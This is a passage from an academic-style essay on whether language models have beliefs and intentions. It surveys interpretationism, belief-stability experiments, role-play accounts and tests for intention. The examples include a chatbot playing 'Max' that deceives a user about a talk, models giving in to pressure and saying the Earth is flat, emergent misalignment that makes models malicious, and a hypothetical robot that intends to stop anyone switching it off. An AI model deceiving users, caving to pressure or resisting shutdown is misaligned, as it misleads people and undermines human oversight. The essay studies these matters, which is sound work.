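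Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Going Whole Hog* (2025), refuse to start from any theory of belief. They start from what people ordinarily say about chatbots:

1. ChatGPT answers questions.
2. Something that answers questions as ChatGPT does knows things.
3. Whatever knows something believes it.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

The argument may depend on an ambiguity in the word "answers". A recorded train timetable answers callers' questions in a thin sense that doesn't require knowledge. If the first premise uses this thin sense, the second premise is doubtful, but if the first uses a richer sense, a sceptic will reject it. Cappelen and Dever insist that people who say ChatGPT answers questions are speaking literally.

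Schwitzgebel expects most people to end up attributing beliefs to robots, whatever philosophers decide. He imagines a nursing robot that left some pills in a drawer yesterday. Someone secretly moves them, and the robot goes to the drawer and asks whether anybody has taken them. It would be very natural to say that the robot believed the pills were there. Schwitzgebel suggests the term "belief\*" for a state that has the outward and inferential dispositions of belief, whether or not it involves consciousness, and predicts that people will stop pronouncing the asterisk. If so, the word "belief" will have changed its meaning, and "robots have beliefs" could become true without answering the question people are asking now.

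### Thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners

Critics object that these theories imply that too many things have beliefs. A thermostat, for example, acts as if it wanted the room at 70 degrees and believed it was at 60.

According to *AI Wellbeing*, interpretationists such as Dennett hold that a system has beliefs only if attributing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermostat fails this test because the rule "if the reading is below the setting, the heating comes on" already predicts everything a working thermostat does. The test also excludes ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed. Lederman and Mahowald say that even if ELIZA fooled someone for an hour, treating it as a look-up table would be more accurate, because that would also predict its mistakes.

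Stalnaker's formula includes no such comparison, so it attributes beliefs to more systems. *AI Wellbeing* accepts that on his theory a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs. Interpretationism is also fairly permissive, since spiders and fish probably meet its conditions for belief. Lederman and Mahowald don't mind this, because having beliefs in their sense requires neither intelligence nor consciousness.

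DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, thinks the test is still too easy to pass. People could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's route by saying that it wants to clean the flat, but in his view this "isn't tracking reality", because words like "want" imply the kind of psychology that living things have. An interpretationist would deny that they imply this. The vacuum cleaner fails her test if its route can be predicted just as easily from its design, which is probably true of most robot vacuum cleaners.

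### Answers that change

A more serious objection for language models is that their answers are unstable. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It said iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He requires a belief\* to stay fairly stable without new evidence and to show up in related answers. He thought models came close to meeting these conditions for common knowledge, such as the capital of France, but did not generally meet them.

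In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models would stand by claims that ought to be very stable, such as that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They challenged eight models available in October 2025, and eight successors available in February 2026, with a fixed series of 20 manoeuvres that contained no new evidence. Some were appeals to friendship, and others were arguments that a model's knowledge is only statistics from its training data. Every model gave way at some point. DeepSeek Reasoner stated that the Earth was flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. Some of the newer models resisted the appeals to friendship but yielded to the philosophical arguments.

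The scoring made failure easy to record. A model counted as giving way at a turn if it did so in even one of five runs, and suspending judgement counted as giving way. The researchers did not test people in the same way. They also note that a model may be going along with the user without saying so.

That last possibility is hard to rule out from text alone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that if a model makes two contradictory statements and takes no other action, nothing shows which one it believes. An observer can watch whether a dog goes for the unattended food. An investigator could similarly give the chatbot tools, let a user persuade it to say there is no talk on Friday, and see whether it still books the room.

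Some instability also follows a pattern. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) considers the other statements that a model doesn't disbelieve, and defines a belief's stability as the share of them that would leave the belief's probability above the threshold for belief. The researchers measured this in 12 models, using statements about city locations, medicines and word meanings. Among beliefs that a model held with the same probability, the less stable ones shifted more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. So a model may have firm beliefs on some matters and only a tendency to waver on others.

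Lederman and Mahowald reply that people also shiver, misspeak and invent memories, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. Whether a system has beliefs depends on how common and how deep its inconsistencies are. Even an invented answer can fit a pattern. For example, a model that wrongly says a professor teaches at Harvard may go on to say that her office is in Cambridge.

The best measurement of this so far is in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. They used 16 prompts for each case, asking for a likelihood estimate in some and a decision in others.

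Some of the decisions were equivalent but looked different. For example, a model might have to decide whether to accuse a player under one of these instructions:

- Accuse if the probability that the player is the werewolf is above 1/3.
- Treat missing a werewolf as twice as bad as accusing an innocent player.
- Treat the accusation as a bet that wins two points if it is right and loses one if it is wrong.

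If the player is the werewolf with probability *p*, the bet earns 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 1/3. The other two instructions have the same threshold.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all its answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision, they used the formula

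*logit Pr(yes) = α + β logit(z)*

where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)), and *α* and *β* are numbers they fitted for each prompt. *β* had to be positive, so that a stronger belief always made "yes" more likely. They estimated *z* from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

For the most capable models, the predictions put the held-out answers in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions often depended on the framing. Many acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet. These framing effects were largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested for them. For the best models, asking for a probability captured over 90% of the predictive value of all the other answers combined.

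These results greatly weaken the claim that models are too unstable to have beliefs. However, they cover only single decisions about yes-or-no questions, and they show much less about desires because the prompts largely supplied the goals. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that further training on code and mathematics made models more consistent, but increasing their size alone did not.

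### Could a theory without beliefs predict as well?

If beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour, a better explanation without them would show that models have none. One possible explanation is that a model is predicting text. Told that Lu is a professor of French history, it may write that she reads French and holds office hours, because its training text connects these things. Lederman and Mahowald accept that this explanation is correct, but find it much harder to use than saying that the model believes Lu is a French history professor, which yields many of the same predictions at once. They expect this to remain true as interpretability improves, just as neuroscience hasn't made it pointless to talk about what people believe.

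Another candidate is that models rely on memorised text and shallow shortcuts. Goldstein and Levinstein reject this, although they don't consider the evidence on models' dispositions to act decisive. Smolin and Wilder's results also count against it. For the most capable models, their formula still predicted well when they fitted it to two areas and two framings and tested it on the third of each. Shortcuts specific to one kind of prompt would not be expected to carry over like that. Using two hidden numbers instead of one, or more flexible curves, brought no detectable improvement. (Some philosophers propose instead that a model is playing a character, which raises the question of whether the character has beliefs.)

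DeVita wants to replace attitudes with "cognitive graphs", which record how a system uses its information to produce an output in response to a query. His substitute for belief, a "B-state", adds an estimate of certainty between 0 and 1. This avoids psychological vocabulary, but a B-state looks a lot like a credence. Dennett's remark about belief-analogues applies here. The graph is not a rival explanation if both descriptions lead to the same predictions by the same reasoning.

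### Quasi-belief

Chalmers (2026), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, has a way to use these ideas without first deciding whether interpretationism is true:

*A system has a quasi-belief that p if its behaviour is interpretable as that of something that believes p.*

Interpretationists give the same condition for belief itself. Chalmers uses it only to define a new term, quasi-belief, and defines quasi-desire in the same way. The prefix does not mean "fake". He argues that language models are "at least" quasi-agents, which leaves open whether they also have real beliefs.

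DeVita objects that quasi-beliefs give "hollow explanations", psychological in name only, and could lead researchers to overlook any richer states a model has. But researchers can predict a model's behaviour from its quasi-beliefs and also examine its internal workings. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that even ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, though the difference between ELIZA and a language model doesn't feel like one of degree. A strict standard of interpretation would exclude ELIZA for the reason Lederman and Mahowald give. It is harder to answer Congdon's other point, that philosophers must eventually determine whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs.

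An interpretationist holds that anything that meets the condition has beliefs. For everyone else, the prefix leaves open whether the system has beliefs. A follower of Fodor still has to look for the right internal token, and a follower of Searle still has to ask whether the system could be conscious.

It is often reasonable to postpone the question of whether a system really has beliefs. If the chatbot quasi-believes that there is a talk and quasi-desires that Paul miss it, the university can predict that it will mislead him again and should stop using it to answer his questions. But on the traditional definition, the chatbot lied to him only if it really believed that its answer was false.

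## Who would hold the beliefs: the model, the character or the conversation

Suppose the university's chatbot tells Paul that there is no talk on Friday and, in another conversation, tells Nadia that there is one. If Steffi gave both answers, she would contradict herself, and we would suspect her of lying to either Paul or Nadia. If Steffi answered Paul and a colleague answered Nadia, both could be honest and one of them mistaken. So whether the chatbot lied to Paul depends partly on whether the same believer gave both answers.

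It is hard to decide whether the model, the character or the conversation would hold the beliefs, because one set of weights can serve thousands of conversations at once, writing as a doctor in one and a conspiracy theorist in another. A lie also requires one agent to hold all the relevant beliefs and intentions. If one member of staff knows about the talk and another, who doesn't, tells Paul there isn't one, nobody has lied to him.

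### Four candidates

The simplest candidate is the model itself, meaning the weights and the architecture that uses them. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports three reasons Chalmers rejects it. A model is an abstract function, which does nothing until a computer runs it. It doesn't change during a conversation, so it can't come to believe what Paul has just typed. Its behavior also varies so much between conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The weights may still store much of what a believer knows without being the believer, just as the connections in Steffi's brain do.

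A copy of the model running on particular hardware does act, but it need not correspond to a single conversation. A data centre in New York may answer Paul's first message, one in Texas his second and one in California his third. A single chip also often works on several conversations at once, so the chip answering Paul may be answering Nadia too.

Chalmers therefore prefers a virtual entity tied to a conversation and its memory. He calls it a thread, which is a series of stretches of processing, each passing the conversation so far to the next. Similarly, an online shopping cart stays the same cart even when different servers store and display it.

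The remaining candidate is the character the model is voicing. By default this is the Assistant, the helpful character that developers train most chatbots to play, but a user can ask for a different character, such as a pirate.

| Candidate | Does it persist? | Can it hold a belief across turns? | Can it act? | Can there be two of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, unchanged | Only what training stored | Not until a computer runs them | No, since identical copies are the same model |
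| Copy on hardware | Yes, but the conversation may move elsewhere | Only if the next turn comes to the same machine | Yes | Yes, and each can serve many conversations |
| Thread | For the whole conversation | Yes | Yes, through whatever hardware it uses | Yes, if someone continues the conversation in two windows |
| Character | While the model stays in character | Yes, while it lasts | Yes, if it is more than a fiction | Yes, even within one conversation |

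Beckmann and Butlin distinguish two versions of the character view. In the first, a mind is a stretch of a single conversation in which the model keeps the same character, so a change of character brings a new mind. In the second, everyone who talks to the Assistant on a given model is talking to the same mind. The second version has a drawback: if two users told the Assistant incompatible things about recent events, it would believe both. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because both differences in belief come from different experiences.

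### Does anything last from one reply to the next?

The philosopher Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that the lasting partner in a conversation with a chatbot is an illusion. Each reply is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and he thinks only the written record connects them.

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more connects them. A language model stores intermediate results for every token it processes and uses them when it writes later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, 64,000 such links (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens) connect 100 earlier tokens to the prediction that follows, and each link carries 128 numbers.

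Birch could answer that when a conversation moves to another server, operators usually send only the transcript, and the new server rebuilds the intermediate results from it. But if the new server runs the same model, the results will be almost identical, so a plan to mislead Paul would reappear.

When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it had settled on "rabbit" before it began writing the line. A second model that took over after the words "His hunger" might plan to end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a change of model brings a new mind, whereas Chalmers thinks the thread continues. Congdon suggests that two models could even take turns writing one token each, and he expects the text would still make sense, though he hasn't tried it. If he is right, Beckmann and Butlin's view would seem to imply that two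 minds wrote each sentence of that text.

### Role play and make-believe

Perhaps none of the candidates has beliefs. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that we should understand a chatbot as playing a role. We can then say that the character believes something, much as we say Hamlet does, without implying that the model believes anything.

"Role play with large language models" uses the game of 20 questions as an example. A person playing fairly thinks of an object at the start and answers with that object in mind. A model may not have chosen one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply several times, it may name different objects, each consistent with its earlier answers.

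Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats the chatbot as a fictional character. On many theories, words mean something only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, follows conventions or has the right causal contact with the world. Mallory argues that the chatbots of the time met none of these conditions, so their output was literally meaningless. On this account, users were playing a game of make-believe with the text as a prop, so they were not deluded. Similarly, an actor can stab Caesar with a banana if the audience treats it as a dagger, whatever the banana farmer intended.

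Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA played a therapist called DOCTOR. He was startled when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and he thought people like her were deluded. Mallory suggests that she just wanted privacy, and compares her to a theatregoer who cries at a character's death.

People can learn facts from this kind of make-believe. A pocket calculator "answers" questions only in make-believe, but people can rely on it because its output matches arithmetic. Likewise, Paul could learn about a talk from a chatbot that never literally says anything. If the chatbot gave the wrong day for the talk, it would be like a faulty calculator.

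Mallory's account explains how people could sensibly talk to a machine with no attitudes, but it doesn't show that chatbots have none. Mallory assumes that chatbots lack intentions and applies the account only to those that existed in 2023.

### When a role has real effects

In *Simulacra as conscious exotica*, Shanahan (2024) puts "merely" in quotation marks when he discusses the idea that these systems are merely role-playing. He and his colleagues had already pointed out that if a chatbot tricks someone into sending real money, it would be little comfort to that person to learn that the chatbot was playing a role. Role play can therefore do real harm, but even when it does, there might be no beliefs behind the role.

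*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) uses interpretationism to make a stronger case. In its example, Roberta and Callum play Dungeons & Dragons as a ruthless queen and a rambling bard. We could predict much of the game just as well from the players' beliefs and desires as from the characters', and the players' would also explain what happens when they stop to argue about the rules. So we don't need to attribute separate minds to the queen and the bard.

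Keeling and Street think a chatbot's character is different because there is no player behind it. Outside conversations, models often don't behave like anything with a coherent psychology, so the character's beliefs and desires give the best available explanation of what the chatbot writes. They contrast the character with Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. A second castaway would have no reason to agree with the first about what Wilson thought, but two users who disagree about a chatbot's character can test their predictions and see who is right.

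Keeling and Street locate the character in the conversation rather than in any model, so the character could continue if the model changed. They don't try to show that interpretationism is true, and a representationalist would want to know what is happening inside the model. Even an interpretationist should ask whether characters are stable enough to predict, and whether there really is no player behind them.

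### How stable is the trained character?

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and recorded the models' activations. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the Assistant. This provides a measure of how far a model has moved from its trained character.

Lu and colleagues then ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which another AI system played the user. The models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even though nobody had told them to play a role. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the scale. The researchers conclude that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant.

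An earlier character can also persist through a model's stored activations. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. After they shifted the stored activations for its earlier replies towards the Assistant, without changing the text, it called itself a "language model" all ten times.

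These results make the character look like a real feature of how the models work, but one that ordinary conversation can change. The models are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be more stable.

### Do attitudes carry over between characters?

Congdon objects that a model's quasi-beliefs reverse as soon as someone tells it to play a villain, so they seem more like predictions about a particular context than psychological states. But an actor can speak completely different lines without changing beliefs.

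Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for this difference inside models. They had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters from the past. They collected false claims that each character would have believed, such as that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether". A truth probe scored each claim on a scale where 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. They also presented the claims as the model's own statements and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked the model questions whose answers depended on the claims.

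| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow topic, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. The comparison with the last row is rough because those tests used different claims, including denials of historical atrocities.

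Prompting the model to play a character also had little effect on the truth scores. A model that has only been told to be Darwin therefore seems to still represent the aether as false while asserting that it exists. However, the probe might be tracking plausibility rather than belief. Andrew Lampinen and colleagues found in 2026 that what looks like a model's representation of truth can change during a conversation to fit the model's role.

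Preferences seem to depend more on the character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemma 3 27B many choices between two tasks and trained a probe to predict from the model's activations how much it favoured each task. The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones when Gemma was playing the Assistant, but the same probe scored harmful tasks higher when Gemma was playing an evil character. By using the probe to adjust Gemma's activations, the researchers could move its chance of choosing a given task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six characters.

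Gemma's characters seem to share an internal scale for rating tasks, but they rate the same tasks differently. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a further set of preferences behind all the characters. Their results were weaker for a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B. Adjusting its activations did not control its choices in the same way, and a probe trained on its Assistant character could not predict the preferences of a version trained to be a sadist.

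Keeling and Street may therefore be only partly right that there is no player. When a prompt changes a model's character, what the model represents as true often stays the same, as it would with a human player, but its preferences don't. A liar needs both a belief and an aim, which seems to favour an owner that includes both, such as the thread, with the character as something like its current personality.

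### A model told to play a liar

Suppose Steffi instructs the chatbot to play Max, who lies to keep his rivals away from talks. Paul can't see this instruction. The chatbot has the calendar, which lists a talk on Friday. When Paul asks whether there is a talk that day, the chatbot replies as Max that there isn't. Paul believes this and stays home. Assume that the owner, if there is one, can have any belief or intention that its place in the table allows. Apart from Steffi, who deceives Paul?

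- **If the owner is the weights, nobody does.** They can't form a belief about this Friday or an intention regarding Paul.
- **If it is a copy on hardware, the machine that wrote the reply does**, provided that it knew about the talk and meant to mislead him. A different machine may have been the first to process Steffi's instruction.
- **If it is the thread, the thread does, provided that it aims to give Paul a false belief.** If it aims only to play Max convincingly, it misleads Paul, but it is less clear that it deceives him.
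- **If it is the character, Max does.** He knows about the talk and wants Paul to miss it.
- **If there is no owner, nobody does.** On Mallory's account, and on the role-play account if the model has no attitudes of its own, Max's lie is only part of a fiction.

Steffi deceives Paul in every case, because she arranged for him to get a false answer. If Paul had written the instruction himself, he would know not to trust Max, so nobody would deceive him.

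The question of who holds the beliefs matters most when no person is behind the lie. If the chatbot had drifted into being Max during a long conversation, Paul would still have missed the talk. Someone who attributes the beliefs to the thread or the character could say that it had deceived him, but on the fictionalist account he would have been misled without anyone deceiving him.

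## What it takes to intend something

When the chatbot plays Max and tells Paul there is no talk, it deceives him only if something, perhaps the thread or the character, intends him to believe that. But planning a future act, acting for a purpose and acting intentionally don't always occur together. Steffi may decide on Monday to keep Paul away from Friday's talk, then drop the plan on Tuesday before acting on it. She may also drum her fingers on the desk intentionally, with no plan or further purpose.

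### Asking why

Anscombe thought that an act is intentional if the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. The question still applies if the agent answers "No particular reason", but not if he answers "I didn't know I was doing that". In her main example, a man moves a pump handle up and down to pump water. He is pumping the water to fill the tank of a house, and he is filling the tank because the water is poisonous and he wants to kill the people who live there. These all describe one act, and he does it intentionally under each description. His arm also throws a shadow on some rocks, but if he hasn't noticed the shadow, he isn't making it intentionally.

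If Paul asks a chatbot why it misinformed him, it will give a reason. But it would give one even if the reason had nothing to do with its earlier reply, so an investigator also needs to know what caused that reply.

### Causes of the right kind

Donald Davidson's account is about causes. As Berkich (2018) sets it out in *Machine Intentions*, someone does A with the intention of doing B if and only if:

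- she has a favourable attitude towards doing B, such as wanting to do it
- she believes that by doing A she will do B
- this attitude and this belief cause her to do A in the right way.

The words "in the right way" are there because of cases like Davidson's climber, who is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows loosening his grip would do it. These thoughts unnerve him so much that his hands slacken and the man falls. His desire and belief cause the movement that satisfies the desire, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

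A causal chain can also deviate after the act. In a case that Berkich adapts from Davidson, Smith boards a plane marked "London" to get to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith boarded intentionally, but he reached England only by luck.

Philosophers don't agree on what the right way is. One common proposal is that an intention has to guide the act as it unfolds. Steffi the liar would change her story to suit if Paul mentioned that he had seen a poster for the talk, whereas the climber's hands weren't adjusting to anything. Suppose researchers erase a state in a chatbot that seems to represent a goal, and the chatbot stops misinforming Paul. This shows that the state made a difference, but the climber's desire also made a difference without guiding the act. To test for guidance, the researchers could vary what Paul already knows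 and check whether the chatbot changes its story in ways that serve the goal.

### Settling on a plan

A diner who most wants the cake doesn't intend to order it until she decides to, even if she is confident that she will order it. Nadia may want to go to the talk more than she wants to have dinner with her sister, and expect that she will go, while still making up her mind. Davidson had hoped to explain intention without treating it as a separate state. By 1978 he accepted that people can intend things they never begin to do, and he identified such an intention with an unconditional judgement that the act is desirable.

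Bratman goes further and treats intentions as a distinct kind of state because of what they do between the decision and the act. Once Nadia intends to go to the talk, she stops weighing it against dinner and won't reconsider without a reason. She works out the means, such as leaving work early, and rules out anything that doesn't fit, such as a Friday afternoon train. A desire need not do any of this. She can want to be at both the talk and the dinner, but she can't sensibly intend both if they clash.

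On this view, an investigator who discovers that a chatbot wants Paul to stay away and expects to tell him something false has not necessarily found an intention.

### Results and side effects

People also foresee results that they don't intend. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for telling the two apart:

*An agent does A with the intention of causing outcome O if guaranteeing that an alternative would also cause O would make the alternative just as good for the agent.*

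Their example is Alice, who waters her plants so that they will grow. Suppose she values their growth at 5 and the effort of watering at −1, and the plants won't grow unless she waters them. Watering will also wet her shoes, which she doesn't mind.

| Situation | Value of watering | Value of not watering |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |
| Plants certain to grow anyway | 4 | 5 |
| Shoes certain to get wet anyway | 4 | 0 |

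If the plants were certain to grow anyway, not watering would be at least as good as watering, so she waters with the intention of making them grow. If her shoes were certain to get wet anyway, she would still have every reason to water, so the wet shoes are a side effect. (If the shoes were new and she did mind, Bratman and Gilbert Harman would allow that she might wet them intentionally without intending to. The test covers only what she intends.)

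The test also works on some harder cases. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would leave the garage alone if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but not if the car were going to burn anyway, so he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car. A robot surgeon operates on a patient who would certainly die otherwise, and the patient dies. The robot didn't intend the death, because the certainty of death without surgery doesn't make withholding surgery any better.

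An agent intends the means in its plan as well as the end. A robot that sets out to fetch coffee intends to get the beans. It also intends to prevent anyone from switching it off before it has finished, if that is a necessary step in its plan.

Some acts have several reasons. Alice gives to charity because it helps people, impresses her friends and lowers her tax bill, and no single benefit would be enough to make her donate. If each benefit is worth 3 and the donation costs 4, donating is worth 9 − 4 = 5. If one benefit were guaranteed anyway, keeping the money would be worth only 3, so the simple test implies that she intends none of them. If any two were guaranteed, keeping the money would be worth 6. Ward and colleagues therefore look for sets of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative at least as good, and that would no longer do so if any outcome were removed. Each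 benefit belongs to such a set, so Alice intends all three. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but it belongs to no such set, so she does not intend to receive it.

The test depends on how the agent sees the situation. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he gets so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle, so he didn't intend to kill the pedestrian. But the climber knew what would happen if he let go. If we treated his letting go as a choice, the test would count it as done to get rid of the weight, since holding on would have been just as good if the weight were going to vanish anyway. The test assumes that the agent made a decision, so it cannot rule out the climber's kind of deviant chain.

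A second version of the test uses only behaviour. The investigator arranges for the outcome to happen anyway and sees whether the agent changes what it does. For example, she could ensure that Paul stays away whatever the chatbot tells him. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice however its situation changes. A thermostat arguably passes the behavioural version, since its heating stays off when sunshine keeps the room at 70 degrees. So the test is better at identifying what an agent is acting for than at showing that something is an agent. It also does not cover intentions for the future, which are central to Bratman's theory.

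### Five marks of an intention

The philosopher Iwan Williams has looked inside language models for something closer to what Bratman describes. In AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, he discusses five marks of human intentions:

- Directive function: like desires, they serve to change the world.
- Distality: they can concern the next second or a retirement decades away.
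- Abstraction: they can be as precise as a dance step or as vague as getting a well-paid job.
- Commitment: they settle on one option and resist reconsideration.
- Planning: they prompt a search for means and rule out conflicting intentions.

He applies these marks to two kinds of internal state that other researchers had found. Eric Todd and colleagues found the first kind, called function vectors. A language model given the pairs "rich, poor", "young, old" and "big, small", followed by "up", answers "down". Todd's team identified a function vector that makes a model produce opposites. When they inserted it while the model was processing the word "common" alone, the model answered "rare". Other function vectors make a model translate into Spanish or name capital cities.

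The second is the "rabbit" feature in Claude's couplet about the carrot, which influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it.

Both kinds of state seem directive, because they push the model towards doing something. The philosopher Ward (2026), who is not the Ward of the formal test, argues that directive representations help explain how a system achieves an outcome when conditions vary. Function vectors fit that description, since the same one works across many prompts. Williams has two reservations. First, if a state's function depends on its history, a model trained only to predict existing text may have no state whose function is to push it to write something. Second, the states can also be active while a model is still reading the prompt, when there is no writing for them to direct.

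He finds a fairly good case for distality and abstraction, though it is unclear how far either extends. The couplet also provides fairly strong evidence of planning. A feature for rhyming with "it" seems to activate features for several suitable words, much as having a goal prompts people to think of ways to achieve it.

The evidence for commitment is the weakest. Someone who intends to spend a week in Denmark doesn't also intend to spend that week in Thailand, but the model's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, and both seemed to influence the line. These states bias the model towards an outcome without settling on one. Since software picks each token partly at random, the same model might end the line with "rabbit" on most runs and "habit" on others.

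Williams's verdict is therefore mixed. According to the summary of his paper on the PhilPeople page *Iwan Williams*, the states are intention-like in many respects but differ from human intentions in important ways. "Artificial Artists and their Intentions", a later entry on the same page that he wrote with several colleagues, is more favourable, concluding that all three kinds of intention that philosophers have required of artists may arise in at least some AI models.

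A model's commitments may exist partly in the text it writes. Once it has written down a plan, the plan stays in the conversation and affects what comes next. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) offers some support for this. When Llama and Qwen models produced random series, their activations predicted later items increasingly well as the context grew, eventually accounting for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama and close to 100% in Qwen. But commitment also requires keeping to a plan when someone offers a bad reason for dropping it, and models that a persistent user can talk into saying the Earth is flat may not be good at that.

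### Planning a few words ahead

Other researchers have tested how far ahead models plan when they don't write the plan down. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that being able to predict a model's later words from its activations isn't enough to show that it plans. If a model could only count 0, 2, 4, 6, its later words would be perfectly predictable without any planning. They count a model as planning only if it has a representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar definition.

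Their simplest test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The expected continuation is "an accountant", so the model needs to anticipate "accountant" in order to choose "an" over the more common "a". They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Only the largest got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Features for the coming word were often active before the model chose the article. Switching them off made a correct "an" less likely. Amplifying them fivefold greatly improved results on sentences where a model had wrongly chosen "a".

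The "accountant" features seem to work largely through other features that promote "an". When the researchers froze the model's other features so that only direct effects remained, the "accountant" features had a much weaker effect on "an". This looks more like reasoning from an end to a means than a direct boost to "an", which could happen without planning.

The results for couplets were weaker. The Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme early but seldom chose the preceding words to lead up to it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models a first line and replaced their activations at the line break with activations from a line that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this made the second line match the other line's rhyme in up to 63% of attempts. The swap had almost no effect in the other models, including Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes could read the coming rhyme there.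 Those models kept relying on the last word of the first line.

How far ahead a model plans also seems to depend on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models that generated sentences from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models that had to find a path retained much more information about later steps.

These experiments support only the claim that some models represent a word before writing it and use it to choose the words that lead up to it. Misleading Paul would take a longer plan, although a model that writes out its reasoning doesn't have to hold the whole plan in its activations.

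### An agent in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a longer series of acts in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time towards a goal on grids ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, with the whole grid shown as text. The model chose an optimal move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to how particular layouts looked.

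In some grids, a locked door blocked the way. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in only 17% of attempts. This is close to the behavioural test of intention, because the model mostly stopped fetching the key once it no longer needed it to reach the goal. Still, in the grids without a door, 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

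Probes trained to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations produced maps that were about 70% accurate and on average put the goal less than two squares from its true position. On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves on the real grid were best moves on the map. Someone who takes a wrong turning because of a bad map may still intend to get home, so these errors need not count against the model's having a goal. But some of the mistakes would match the map by chance, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the map (about 87% against 83%).

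Another probe was used to test for plans by predicting the model's upcoming moves. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe identified the next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the model reasoned, the probe got all of the next five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

The study did not establish that the model uses such maps and plans to choose its moves. Editing the model's activations changed its moves only when the researchers edited every layer at once. The prompt also supplied the goal, so whether a machine's goals are ever its own remains an open question.

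### Do words need intentions behind them?

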